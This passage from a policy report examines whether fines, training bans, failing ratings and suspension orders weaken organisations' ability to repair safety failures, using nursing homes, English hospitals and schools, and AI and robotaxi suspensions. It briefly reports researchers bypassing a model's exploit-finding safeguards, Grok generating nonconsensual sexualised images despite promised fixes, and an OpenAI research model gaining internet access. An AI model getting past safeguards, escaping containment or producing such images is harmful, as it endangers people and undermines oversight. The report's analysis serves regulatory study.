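| One day to under two | $29,958 | −1.48 points |
| Two days to under three | $52,009 | −2.49 points |
| Three days or more | $109,694 | −3.56 points |

These changes are much bigger than the fines. One day's costs are about 0.27% of a year's, so a fine equal to one to two days' costs should reduce the margin by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points. The margin fell by about three to five times that. Schumacher suggests that legal costs and damage to the home's reputation may account for some of the difference. CMS may also have stopped payments for new residents at the same time, which he couldn't measure.

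Part of the fall could be the cost of repairs, because a home that pays for new equipment, outside advisers or more expensive temporary nurses after a bad inspection will make less profit that year. Schumacher's adjustment for the number of care hours would remove only some of this effect. Alternatively, the home may already have been in financial trouble and broken the rules because it had cut costs. The figures therefore don't show whether a home had become less able to make repairs or was making them.

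Fines could still push some homes to close. Schumacher cites a California study in which homes whose margins fell by at least five points were more than twice as likely to close within five years. Margins fell by less than that on average after the largest fines, but some homes must have lost more than the average. Short-term debt barely rose, which suggests that most homes did not need to borrow heavily. Schumacher didn't test whether care got worse and did not identify a level at which a fine becomes destabilising. He also warns against reading his results as a case for lower fines in general, since a fine has to hurt to deter.

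Researchers with federal funding plan to use residents' records from 2011 to 2024 to examine whether fines deter poor care or make it worse by straining nursing homes' finances, according to the National Institute on Aging's *Understanding the Role of Nursing Home Enforcement and Oversight*.

### The ban on training nurse aides

A large fine can directly reduce a nursing home's capacity by stopping it from training its own nurse aides, who do most of the hands-on work, such as washing and feeding residents. About a fifth of homes have programmes to train aides, and a home loses the right to run one for two years if CMS fines it $13,690 or more. The law sets the threshold at $5,000 before adjustment for inflation, and CMS's *LTC-HHA-Hospice-CLIA Calculation of CMP Adjustments* gives the current figure, which applies to fines since 28 January 2026.

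The ban on nurse aide training was still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *State review and approval of nurse aide training and competency evaluation programs*. A home can also be banned without being fined, for example if an inspection finds problems serious enough to lead to an extended inspection. Students who have already started may finish their course. A home can ask CMS to lift the ban if the fine had nothing to do with the quality of care, and a state can sometimes let an outside organisation teach at the home if there is no other course within a reasonable distance.

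The ban lasts two years even if a later inspection finds the home fully compliant, which LeadingAge New York criticizes in *Loss of Nurse Aide Training Program*. A home that had too few aides could therefore hire enough to fix the problem in six months and still be unable to train replacements for another 18. In Skilled Nursing News' *‘Bad Policy’* (2023), the head of Iowa's nursing-home association called the rule "completely arbitrary and counterproductive". His members would benefit from its repeal, but the objection to the fixed period is sound.

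Residents' advocates defend the ban in NursingHome411's *Protect Nursing Home Nurse Aide Training Requirements* (2020). They argue that a home with very poor care will teach new aides bad habits, and that moving its nurses from the wards to the classroom puts residents at risk. Their concern about teaching seems justified in one of their examples, a New York home where inspectors watched staff change five wound dressings and saw mistakes in all five. CMS fined the home $29,188, which triggered the ban.

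Their other example shows that the size of a fine is a poor guide to a home's ability to train. A resident of a Connecticut home with a history of self-harm drank hand sanitiser that someone had left out, and was hospitalised with respiratory failure. CMS fined the home $10,000, just under the threshold at the time, so it kept the right to train.

The advocates also said that few homes were likely to face the ban, because CMS then usually imposed a single fine for each violation, and the average fine was below the threshold. That argument is weaker now, because daily fines made up more than two-thirds of the total in 2023 and averaged $57,567 in 2024. But when the advocates wrote, nobody had a national count of homes that had lost their programmes, so it is hard to say how much training the rule prevents.

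CMS itself wants more aides, and in April 2026 it told states how to make training easier to provide, for example by allowing remote supervision. Its *Clarification regarding Nurse Aide Training Competency Evaluation Program* (2026) also restated the two-year ban. States can use money from fines to advertise training courses, and they had $713.6 million of it unspent in January 2026, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Nursing Home CMP Fund Balances Rise to $713.6M* (2026). A bill from Representative Ron Estes would narrow the grounds for refusing approval, but congress.wiki's *Ensuring Seniors Access to Quality Care Act* (2026) shows no progress since its introduction in January.

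### How far this applies to AI developers

Most of the hospital studies measured whether care improved, not whether hospitals were still able to improve it. A hospital may change nothing after a penalty because it can't afford to, because the penalty is too small to bother with, or because nobody knows how to prevent the problem. These cases would all look the same in Sankaran's data. To tell them apart, researchers would have to track what hospitals spend on safety after a penalty, as Ziedan did for heart attacks.

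Small penalties are also a weak test of either view. The EU's maximum fine for AI developers would be larger, relative to revenue, than nearly all the nursing-home fines in Schumacher's 2023 figures. But Anthropic could pay such a fine from its reserves, whereas many nursing homes have almost nothing put aside. The nursing-home evidence is more relevant to an AI start-up with a few months' cash. It suggests that the total cost of a sanction could be several times the fine, which a regulator should allow for when judging what the start-up can pay.

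AI developers may also find it easier to respond to a penalty. To prevent infections, a hospital has to change the habits of hundreds of staff, and each condition needs its own programme. A developer can give all its users a corrected model within a day or so, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Fines could therefore bring results faster at AI developers than at hospitals, at least when the developer knows what to correct. A developer that doesn't know is in much the same position as a hospital with no proven way to prevent a complication.

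Detection bias probably affects AI more strongly than hospitals. Developers run many of their own tests and keep the records of how people use their models, so they control much of what a regulator can count. Suppose one developer reviews a million conversations a month for dangerous advice and finds 200 cases, while another reviews 10,000 and finds 5. The second developer's rate is two and a half times as high, but a regulator that counted reported cases would penalise the first. The regulator could avoid this by running the same tests on both models itself. CMS can't do this with hospitals because it can't send identical patients to each one.

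The clearest parallel to the training ban is an order that restricts who may work on a model. The June 2026 export-control order kept foreign employees away from two Anthropic models, and the company could have needed some of them for a repair. Such a restriction may be justified if those people are part of the danger. If they aren't, it only makes the repair harder, and a fixed term would keep them away even after the fault was repaired.

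## Hospitals and schools after being publicly rated as failing

Hospitals and schools in England pay no fine when inspectors publicly rate them as failing, but their doctors and teachers may choose to work somewhere with a better reputation. These hospitals and schools are therefore a test of whether losing staff, without being fined, is enough to make an organisation less able to fix its failures.

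### How Special Measures worked in hospitals

In July 2013 the health service in England put 11 hospital trusts into a new regime called Special Measures for Quality. A trust is a public body that runs hospitals or other services, such as ambulances. Officials created the regime after inquiries into poor care at one trust and high death rates at others, and modelled it on school inspection (Fulop, Capelas Barbosa and colleagues, 2023, *Rapid evaluation of the Special Measures for Quality and challenged provider regimes*). Another 25 trusts had entered by late 2019, and the health service replaced the regime in 2021.

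The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health services, rated trusts on leadership and on whether their care was safe, effective, caring and responsive. A trust usually entered Special Measures if the CQC found its leadership and at least one other area inadequate. The CQC recommended entry, and NHS Improvement, which then oversaw trusts, made the decision. The CQC aimed to inspect again after about a year, and NHS Improvement decided when the trust could leave.

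Trusts given the label also received help from NHS Improvement, which usually appointed an improvement director, an outsider who worked with the board on a plan. It could also pair the trust with another that had dealt with similar problems, and the trust could apply for up to £500,000. In 2018–19 NHS Improvement spent an average of about £388,000 on each trust in the regime, a small sum for organisations whose budgets usually run to hundreds of millions of pounds. At the case-study trusts, a third of the spending went on training to change the culture and about a fifth on the quality and safety of the workforce.

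Trusts also had to spend a lot of time showing regulators what they were doing. One trust's oversight group started with more than 30 members and met every month, and staff had to prepare papers for each meeting. Some managers complained that regulators wanted lasting changes within weeks.

NHS Improvement kept a second list, of "challenged providers", which were trusts it thought might soon need Special Measures. These trusts could get similar help, including up to £200,000 each, but the list wasn't published.

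### What happened to hospital staff

Fulop and colleagues studied eight trusts in detail, two from each of four groups that ranged from trusts that had clearly improved to trusts that had spent at least two years in Special Measures. They interviewed staff and local health officials, read documents and, at four trusts, observed meetings. They also analysed national performance and workforce figures for the 62 trusts that had been in Special Measures or on the unpublished list, and calculated the cost of the help.

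Interviewees said staff had felt shocked, angry and ashamed when their trust entered Special Measures, although some were relieved that managers would finally have to act. Many later saw it as a push the trust had needed. Senior managers worked long hours and feared for their jobs, and seven of the eight trusts changed their leadership. At five trusts, interviewees credited the new leaders with improvements. They were less happy when leaders kept changing, because priorities changed each time.

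Some trusts took front-line staff away from patients to run improvement projects, which was hard in services that were already stretched. Trusts with enough money could hire agency staff to fill the gaps, but agency staff cost more and often needed training.

Interviewees believed that the stigma made it harder to recruit and keep staff. They may be right, but high turnover was also among the reasons trusts had entered Special Measures. National figures don't settle the matter, because the researchers did not measure how vacancies changed after trusts entered either scheme. On entry, vacancy rates were not significantly different from the national average, but data existed for only 19 trusts. Sickness absence showed no clear change while trusts were in the schemes and fell after they left.

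Staff surveys suggest that morale recovered at some trusts. When trusts entered the regime, their results were unusually poor in six of the survey's nine areas. By the time they left, they had gained on similar trusts in five areas, including staff engagement and safety culture, by 0.13 to 0.22 points on a ten-point scale. But these comparisons cover only 14 to 17 trusts, all of which had improved enough to leave. Trusts where good staff kept resigning would be more likely to stay in the regime and so be missing from the figures.

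### Whether hospital care improved

The researchers compared each trust with the national average before and after it entered either scheme. The table gives the immediate change, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely trusts differ).

| Measure | Trend before entry | Change on entry |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency waits over four hours | Similar to national trend | Improved by 0.19 |
| Deaths, adjusted for the mix of patients | Similar to national trend | Improved by 0.10 |
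| Delays in discharging patients | Worse than national trend | Improved by 0.11 |
| Waits over 18 weeks for planned treatment | Worse than national trend | No clear change |
| Cancer waits over 62 days | Similar to national trend | No clear change |
| Emergency caesarean rate | Better than national trend | Rose by 0.12 |

While trusts stayed in the schemes, their emergency waits and death rates also kept improving relative to those of other trusts. These gains are modest, and some may be the usual recovery after a bad period, but they make it unlikely that the schemes left most trusts less able to improve.

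The effect of the public label is harder to determine because the researchers analysed trusts in Special Measures together with those on the unpublished list. The results therefore combine the effects of stigma, money, outside help and new managers. A regulator that copied only the label could not expect the same improvement.

Improvement was also slow. Of the 36 trusts that entered Special Measures, 16 left within two years, and four later returned. Those that left took 27 months on average. (The study's abstract gives the two-year figure as 15.8%, but that seems to cover only the 19 trusts in the cost analysis.) Trusts that had not left tended to have unstable leadership, old buildings or equipment, and trouble keeping staff. Fulop and colleagues recommended allowing two to three years for lasting change and giving staff some slack to carry it out.

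The unpublished list might have spared trusts some of the stigma, and officials thought it had kept several of them out of Special Measures. But 18 of the 47 trusts on it entered Special Measures anyway, and nobody knows how many of the others would have without the list.

### One failed school inspection

The effect of a public verdict is easier to isolate in schools, because many that fail an inspection get no extra money. Allen and Burgess (2012), in *How should we treat under-performing schools?*, used a regression discontinuity design to compare secondary schools in England that only just failed inspections between 2002/03 and 2008/09 with those that only just passed.

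Allen and Burgess built a numerical score for how close each school had come to failing, since Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, did not give one. They based it on inspectors' grades for separate aspects of the school, such as leadership and value for money, with 19 grades in the first year and as many as 65 later. Their preferred sample was the 200 best schools that failed and the 200 worst that passed.

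A school that only just failed received a Notice to Improve. Ofsted published the verdict, and the local press usually reported it. Inspectors came back within six to eight months, then again after about a year for a full inspection. The school could carry on as normal and received no new funds. Ofsted had a harsher category, also called Special Measures, for schools whose leaders seemed unable to put things right. These schools faced restrictions on hiring newly qualified teachers, which could make a staff shortage worse, as the ban on training nurse aides could.

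Two years after the inspection, exam results had risen by 0.103 pupil-level standard deviations more at the schools that narrowly failed than at those that narrowly passed, equivalent to about one grade higher in one or two of a pupil's best eight subjects. The first-year gain was about half as large, probably because pupils were already midway through two-year courses. The improvement lasted into the third and fourth years. Results in maths and English also rose, which suggests that schools had not simply moved pupils to easier subjects. The weakest pupils gained less than others.

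The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Results had often dipped just before an inspection, and when Allen and Burgess used a longer run of earlier years as the baseline, the gain fell to between 0.03 and 0.06. Their estimates were too imprecise to be useful when they included only the 100 schools on each side of the line, or when they allowed for a more complicated relationship between a school's score and its later progress.

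Failed schools showed little sign of a downward spiral. Their intake fell by about five pupils, from a typical 180, and the fall could easily have been due to chance. New pupils were no poorer or less able than before. Failed schools seemed more likely to change their headteacher within two years, but Allen and Burgess had no data on how many other teachers left. They thought the schools had responded to public shame and to being told that their performance was unacceptable. They also warned that the result probably doesn't apply to schools with severe problems.

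### Years of poor grades

According to SecEd's *A vicious cycle*, Bernardita Munoz-Chereau, Jo Hutchinson and Melanie Ehren identified 580 "stuck" schools, which Ofsted had inspected at least three times between 2005 and 2018 and graded below good every time. They matched these with 580 otherwise similar schools that had escaped this run of grades, and held 56 interviews and focus groups at 16 schools.

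Hutchinson wrote in Tes' *‘Stuck’ schools* (2022) that 73% of the teachers at stuck primary schools left over five years, compared with 54% at other primary schools. If teachers left at a steady rate, stuck schools lost about 23% of their remaining original staff each year, and other schools lost 14%. The figures for secondary schools were similar.

A poor grade can lead some parents to choose another school. Because funding depends on the number of pupils, the school then has less money to attract teachers. The remaining pupils tend to come from poorer families and may need more support. A change of headteacher can also unsettle the staff. At primary schools stuck on poor grades, a new head was followed by more teachers leaving, slower pupil progress and further bad inspections, according to Tes' *Joining MAT has ‘no positive effect’ on struggling primaries*. New leaders at hospital trusts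 were better regarded, at least when they stayed in post.

But a grade below good was only a "modest contributing factor" in schools staying stuck, according to the researchers' policy brief, *How to support the improvement of 'stuck' schools?* (Nuffield Foundation). Stuck schools also had more poverty, more pupils with special educational needs and more pupils moving in and out during the year. Many other schools had most of the same difficulties and still earned better grades. Having good or outstanding schools nearby was a stronger predictor of getting stuck than a school's own exam results, perhaps because teachers and parents could choose those schools instead.

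*Place-based disparities faced by stuck schools in England* (Ehren, Hutchinson and Muñoz-Chereau, 2023) put more weight on inspections than the team's earlier work had. It described cycles in which disadvantaged schools received worse grades, lost more teachers and then received worse grades again. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, had already accepted in *How stuck schools are overcoming isolation* (2020) that inspection, as part of the wider accountability system, had "some responsibility" for stuck schools' lack of progress.

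The study can't show exactly how much damage the grades did. Matching makes two groups of schools alike only in what researchers can measure, so a weak headteacher might be the cause of both a school's staff losses and its poor grades. Some headteachers and teachers at stuck schools also told the researchers that they valued Ofsted's role in helping them improve.

### How one verdict can help and several can harm

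The two school studies conflict less than they seem to. Allen and Burgess compared failing schools with schools that Ofsted had rated satisfactory, the lowest passing grade. Satisfactory was still below good, so schools in both groups could later have become stuck. Their study measures the effect of a harsher grade at one inspection, while the study of stuck schools examines what happens when poor grades continue for 13 years.

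The schools also had different resources. Schools with a Notice to Improve had leaders whom inspectors considered capable, and most kept their pupils and therefore their funding. Stuck schools were often in medium-sized towns and cities that struggled to attract teachers. Tes reported that stuck primary schools received £550 more per pupil than other schools, but stuck secondary schools received only £80 more.

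If a bad verdict makes some teachers leave and the rest work harder, a school can improve at first and then weaken, because departures can add up but extra effort has a limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a school has 100 teachers, and its first bad verdict makes 10 leave and the other 90 get 20% more done. The school now does as much as 108 teachers did before. If a second verdict drives away another 10% but the rest are already working as hard as they can, the school does the work of about 97. After a third, it does the work of about 87. A school that can replace the teachers who leave before the next inspection avoids this decline.

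More inspections are not always better. The stuck-schools team thought some schools had been inspected so often that they had no time to finish their improvements, and the Education Policy Institute's *'Stuck' schools* (2022) says that recovery became harder the longer a poor rating lasted. But a regulator that stopped inspecting a school to protect its staff would also stop finding out whether pupils were still getting a poor education. In 2024 the government ended single overall grades for state schools but kept inspections.

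### Whether AI safety staff would react in the same way

Public ratings of AI developers have come mainly from outside government. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, began grading developers on safety in December 2024, when its highest grade was a C. Employees can dismiss a campaign group's grade more easily than an official finding that their company is unsafe. Evidence from hospitals and schools can suggest how AI developers' employees might react to an official finding, but not how many would leave.

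Safety researchers can probably change employers more easily than most teachers. Several frontier developers have offices in or near San Francisco, so a researcher can often accept a rival's higher offer without moving house. If regulators graded one developer as failing and its competitors as good, the developer could lose staff to them, as a stuck school can to better schools nearby. If every developer received a poor grade, staff would have less reason to switch.

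Staff departures could also do more damage at an AI developer than at a hospital. A large hospital has many nurses who can do similar work, but a developer can't easily replace the people who trained a faulty model. When a company makes layoffs, as the driverless-car company Cruise did after its suspension, managers can try to keep the people needed for a repair, but they can't choose who resigns. The first to leave may be those whom competitors most want. Their skills would remain in the industry, but not at the company with the faulty model.

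An AI regulator would also struggle to provide the kind of help that hospital trusts received. NHS Improvement could send in an experienced manager or ask another hospital to share its methods. But many of the people best able to repair a frontier model work for its developer's competitors, and few companies would want competitors to see how they train their models.

On the other hand, safety staff may agree with the regulator, like the hospital staff who felt relieved when their trust entered Special Measures. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, he joined Anthropic within the month, and OpenAI disbanded the team he had led. The case shows how quickly a developer can lose part of its capacity for safety work without a sanction, but not how staff respond to one, because no regulator had publicly criticised OpenAI's safety work. A public verdict that made managers provide the computing power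 Leike had wanted might have persuaded some of the team to stay.

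## AI developers after suspension orders

Governments have rarely ordered AI developers to stop offering a product. The four orders in the table stopped different shares of each company's business, so the companies had different amounts of money, data and staff time left for the repair. The last row covers a voluntary pause by OpenAI.

| Company | What stopped | What could continue | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
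| Anthropic | Two models, for all customers | Sales of its other models | 12–30 June 2026 |
| xAI (Grok) | Access in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | The service everywhere else | January 2026, to 1 February in Indonesia |
| Cruise | Driverless cars in California | Cars with safety drivers, and all driving in other states | From 24 October 2023, never lifted |
| Waymo | Driverless cars on California freeways | Driverless cars on city streets | From 11 November 2026 |
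| OpenAI (voluntary) | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Products already on sale | 20 September–1 October 2026 |

### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable's safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

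The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 the next afternoon and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order gave Anthropic's engineers little information about what to fix. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce relied on two legal powers, one over emerging technologies and one over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But an engineer can't work out which behaviour to change just from knowing that the wrong people might use a model. Anthropic said that day that officials had described the bypass only verbally, and that it had found a report it believed was the basis for the order.

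It also wasn't clear that a repair would end the suspension. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could do little to speed that up.

Anthropic repaired the fault by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and responses and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon described in more than 99% of cases. Training it was a much smaller job than retraining Fable, and the company already had people to do it. In the month before the launch, it had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. According to Anthropic, government testers tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed that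 they were "extraordinarily strong".

The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, particularly in everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure, but even a small rise could affect many users. Suppose people send Fable 10 million coding requests a day, and 100 of them use the bypass. The classifier would stop 99 of those. If it also blocked an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, that would be about 50,000 a day, or roughly 500 for every bypass it stopped.

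Anthropic objected that the bypass had exposed no unusual capability. It tested less capable models, including some from competitors, and found that many could find the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the bypass had only let through requests within that margin. Fable also passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model that was among those able to find the flaws. The repair may therefore have made the public only slightly safer. However, Amazon's report showed only what its researchers had tried, and officials could reasonably worry that someone would take the technique further.

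The order probably made Anthropic more willing to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company had at first called the problem "not a real issue" and said it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic publicly called the order a misunderstanding on 12 June, and by 30 June it had a new classifier. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

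These promises make it harder to say what ended the suspension. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited progress in the talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases when he let some organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The government also had reasons to hurry, because American companies and agencies wanted Mythos to defend their systems. Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions got access that day.

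Anthropic had large cash reserves and could easily afford the suspension. Its revenue rose about 45% in the following quarter. This was slower growth than before, which Mowshowitz blamed on weaker products and Fable's rules for keeping customer data, without mentioning the order. The harm to Anthropic's reputation is harder to measure. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, a software executive said that security managers around the world had become wary of relying on models that could vanish from the market. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned in its prospectus that similar orders could hurt its standing with customers and employees. A customer with staff in Canada had already sued the government over the loss of Fable 5.

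### Whether the ban on foreign staff slowed the repair

The June order is the clearest case so far of a sanction directly reducing a developer's ability to fix safety failures. Foreign employees lost access to both models on 12 June. They could use Mythos 5 again after 14 days, but Lutnick's letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place until 30 June. Access to Mythos 5 let them work with the underlying model again, but not with Fable 5's safeguards, which contained the fault.

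Nobody has published a reliable count of the people affected. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions estimates that 30% to 70% of Anthropic's employees were foreign. The ban covered fewer people than the number born abroad, because permanent residents count as "US persons" under the export rules. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that this exempted Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at the company, despite rumours that he had lost access.

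The employees who did lose access could still use Opus 4.8, but probably worked more slowly. According to the forum post, Anthropic staff informally estimated that Mythos made their research about four times as fast, while another estimate was 1.55 times. If the lower estimate is right, work that took ten days with Mythos would take up to fifteen and a half without it. The classifier is a separate system, so engineers could perhaps have worked on it without using either banned model, but they would have needed Fable to test the two together.

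Anthropic has not said whether the suspension delayed the repair. The suspension lasted 18 days, so even if it had doubled the repair time, it would have added no more than nine days. A delay of that length would matter far more if the fault were hurting people while the model stayed on sale.

The lack of explanation may have caused at least as much trouble. According to New York Times reporting in NDTV's *"What To Believe?" US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, many employees still didn't understand the reason for the order nearly a week later, and managers' explanations had changed several times. The team building the classifier presumably knew more than the colleagues who were wondering what to tell clients. But senior technical staff also had to spend time with officials. Three of them were due at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and Semafor described the talks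 that followed as intense and daily. Some of that time must have helped the repair, because Anthropic could learn from the talks what the government wanted.

The ban could also have a lasting effect on how companies assign safety work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that testing an unreleased model for dangerous knowledge could reveal export-controlled information to the tester. A developer that fears another order might keep foreign employees away from such tests, leaving fewer people to look for faults.

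### Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. In late December 2025, many users discovered they could use it to undress people in photographs. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok made in the last week of the year and found that more than half of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing, according to Harvey (2026), in *Musk's Grok blocked by Indonesia, Malaysia over sexualized images in world first*.

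xAI made its first change before any government blocked the service. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, as Fortune (2026) reported, but anyone could still use the feature free on Grok's own website and app. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines soon afterwards. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then the UK's communications regulator had also opened an investigation, and officials in the EU and India had raised concerns, so the blocks were only part of the pressure on xAI.

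All three countries restored access after the company made promises. It told the Philippines that it would exclude all pornographic content, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). Malaysia lifted its block after nearly two weeks. It cited confirmation of new safety measures but didn't identify them. Indonesia took three weeks and imposed more conditions. It accepted a written commitment to measures that included procedures for handling incidents and limits on some features, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). It said it would keep checking whether the measures worked and threatened another suspension if they didn't.

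The fixes did not work well, at least outside those countries. AI Forensics found soon after the 14 January announcement that Grok could still make sexualised images of people, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Nine Reuters journalists in the United States and Britain then tested it with clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, five days later, according to Dagens' *Despite controversies and restrictions, Grok still generates nonconsensual sexualized images*. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the fall could be due to chance. The fixes mostly reduced the number of such images posted by Grok's public account, while the chatbot still produced them in private.

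In June 2026 Wired again found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's platform, some of them realistic. According to InternetUA's *ШІ Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), some disappeared after Wired asked about them. Canada's privacy commissioner had said there was no evidence yet that the new limits were working.

Lack of capacity is a poor explanation for this. The blocks left xAI with its staff, and with its income and user data from almost everywhere in the world. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta consistently refused similar requests from the Reuters testers, so a repair was technically possible. xAI had a small safety team, and several members had left in the weeks before the scandal. But Harvey reported, citing a source with knowledge of the company, that Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok. In May SpaceX, xAI's parent company,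 told potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, including some about Grok, so it could also afford more safety staff.

The tests don't show whether Grok became safer in the countries that had blocked it. X said it would impose extra limits in places where such images are illegal, so users in Jakarta may have had a stricter chatbot than the journalists in London. If so, the blocks could have made Grok safer in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines without fixing the fault elsewhere.

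### Cruise

Cruise, a driverless taxi company controlled by General Motors, is the case most often cited as a warning about suspensions. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test its cars in California with a safety driver behind the wheel.

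Cruise made the immediate repair quickly. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of staying still. About two weeks after the suspension, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said its update would have kept the car where it was. The engineers had the car's recordings of the crash, so they didn't need new driverless trips to find the cause.

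Cruise then stopped much more driving than the order required. On 26 October it halted driverless cars in every state. In mid-November it also took its cars with safety drivers off public roads, and it did not resume automated driving with safety drivers until May 2024, in Phoenix. For about six months Cruise collected no new data from automated driving on public roads, although even California would have allowed it to. It may have had good reason to stop, since it had lost the public's trust and didn't yet know what else was wrong.

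Cruise also lost its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, who resigned in November 2023. In December it dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, almost a quarter of its workforce, mainly in commercial and corporate roles. These cuts did less harm to the work of fixing safety failures than losing as many engineers would have, and they may even have helped, because some of the problems were in management. In January 2024 the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that staff had tried to show officials the full video of the crash over a faulty internet connection, and had then not told them that the car had dragged the woman.

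Cruise's silence about the dragging is one reason the case is weak evidence of the effect of a suspension alone. California acted three weeks after the crash, once it had seen the full video, and might have imposed a milder order if Cruise had described the dragging at the start. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. Including penalties from the federal road-safety agency and California's utilities regulator, its fines totalled about $2.1 million.

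GM reported an operating loss of $732 million on Cruise for July to September 2023, before the crash, and $2.7 billion for the whole year. At the full-year rate, Cruise lost the amount of the fines about every seven hours. Fares brought in very little by comparison, so the suspension directly cost Cruise little cash.

Cruise depended on funding from GM, which cut its budget after the suspension but put in another $850 million in June 2024. That December, GM stopped funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. The suspension probably contributed to GM's decision, because Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, had kept carrying passengers while Cruise was off the road. But GM might have given up anyway on a business that was losing billions a year, and Cruise made its own position worse by misleading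 regulators and halting service everywhere it operated.

### Waymo

Three years later, on 11 November 2026, California issued a much narrower order against Waymo. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt. Like Cruise, it went further than the order required, by pausing driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. But its cars kept running on city streets, where they still gave more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

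Waymo's rides on city streets keep money coming in and give engineers new data every day. City streets, like freeways, have roadworks and police officers directing traffic, so Waymo can still study how its cars respond to both. But to learn how a corrected car behaves at freeway speed, it would need simulations, closed tracks or cars with safety drivers.

Waymo's safety record is another reason for a narrow order. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is roughly right, taking all its cars off the road would have put many passengers in more dangerous ones. But the figure mostly reflects ordinary driving and doesn't show that the cars can cope with a closed freeway.

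It is too early to judge the repair. By 30 November Waymo had issued two safety recalls and had a fix for only one, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo could clearly still work on its cars, but the second freeway pause in a year suggests its earlier changes had not solved every problem.

### OpenAI's own pause

From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes what the company changed. Its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also began to require safety cases,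 which are written, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. Staff review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

OpenAI kept almost everything it needed for the repair during the pause in training. The fault was in the systems around the models, so engineers did not need new data from the public to find it. They still had access to the models and records, and customers could still use the company's products. The pause may have freed people and computing power for the repair. The main harm to OpenAI was probably a delay to its next models, which matters to a company with close competitors.

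However, OpenAI decided when to stop and when the repair was good enough to start again, and the description of the new controls comes from the company itself. The pause was its second in about five weeks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that the company announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning on 18 August. That first pause came after the attack on Hugging Face and did not prevent the September incident. The company may also have been trying to avoid a sanction, so the case doesn't show that developers would stop voluntarily if regulators had no power to make them.

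### Full and partial suspensions

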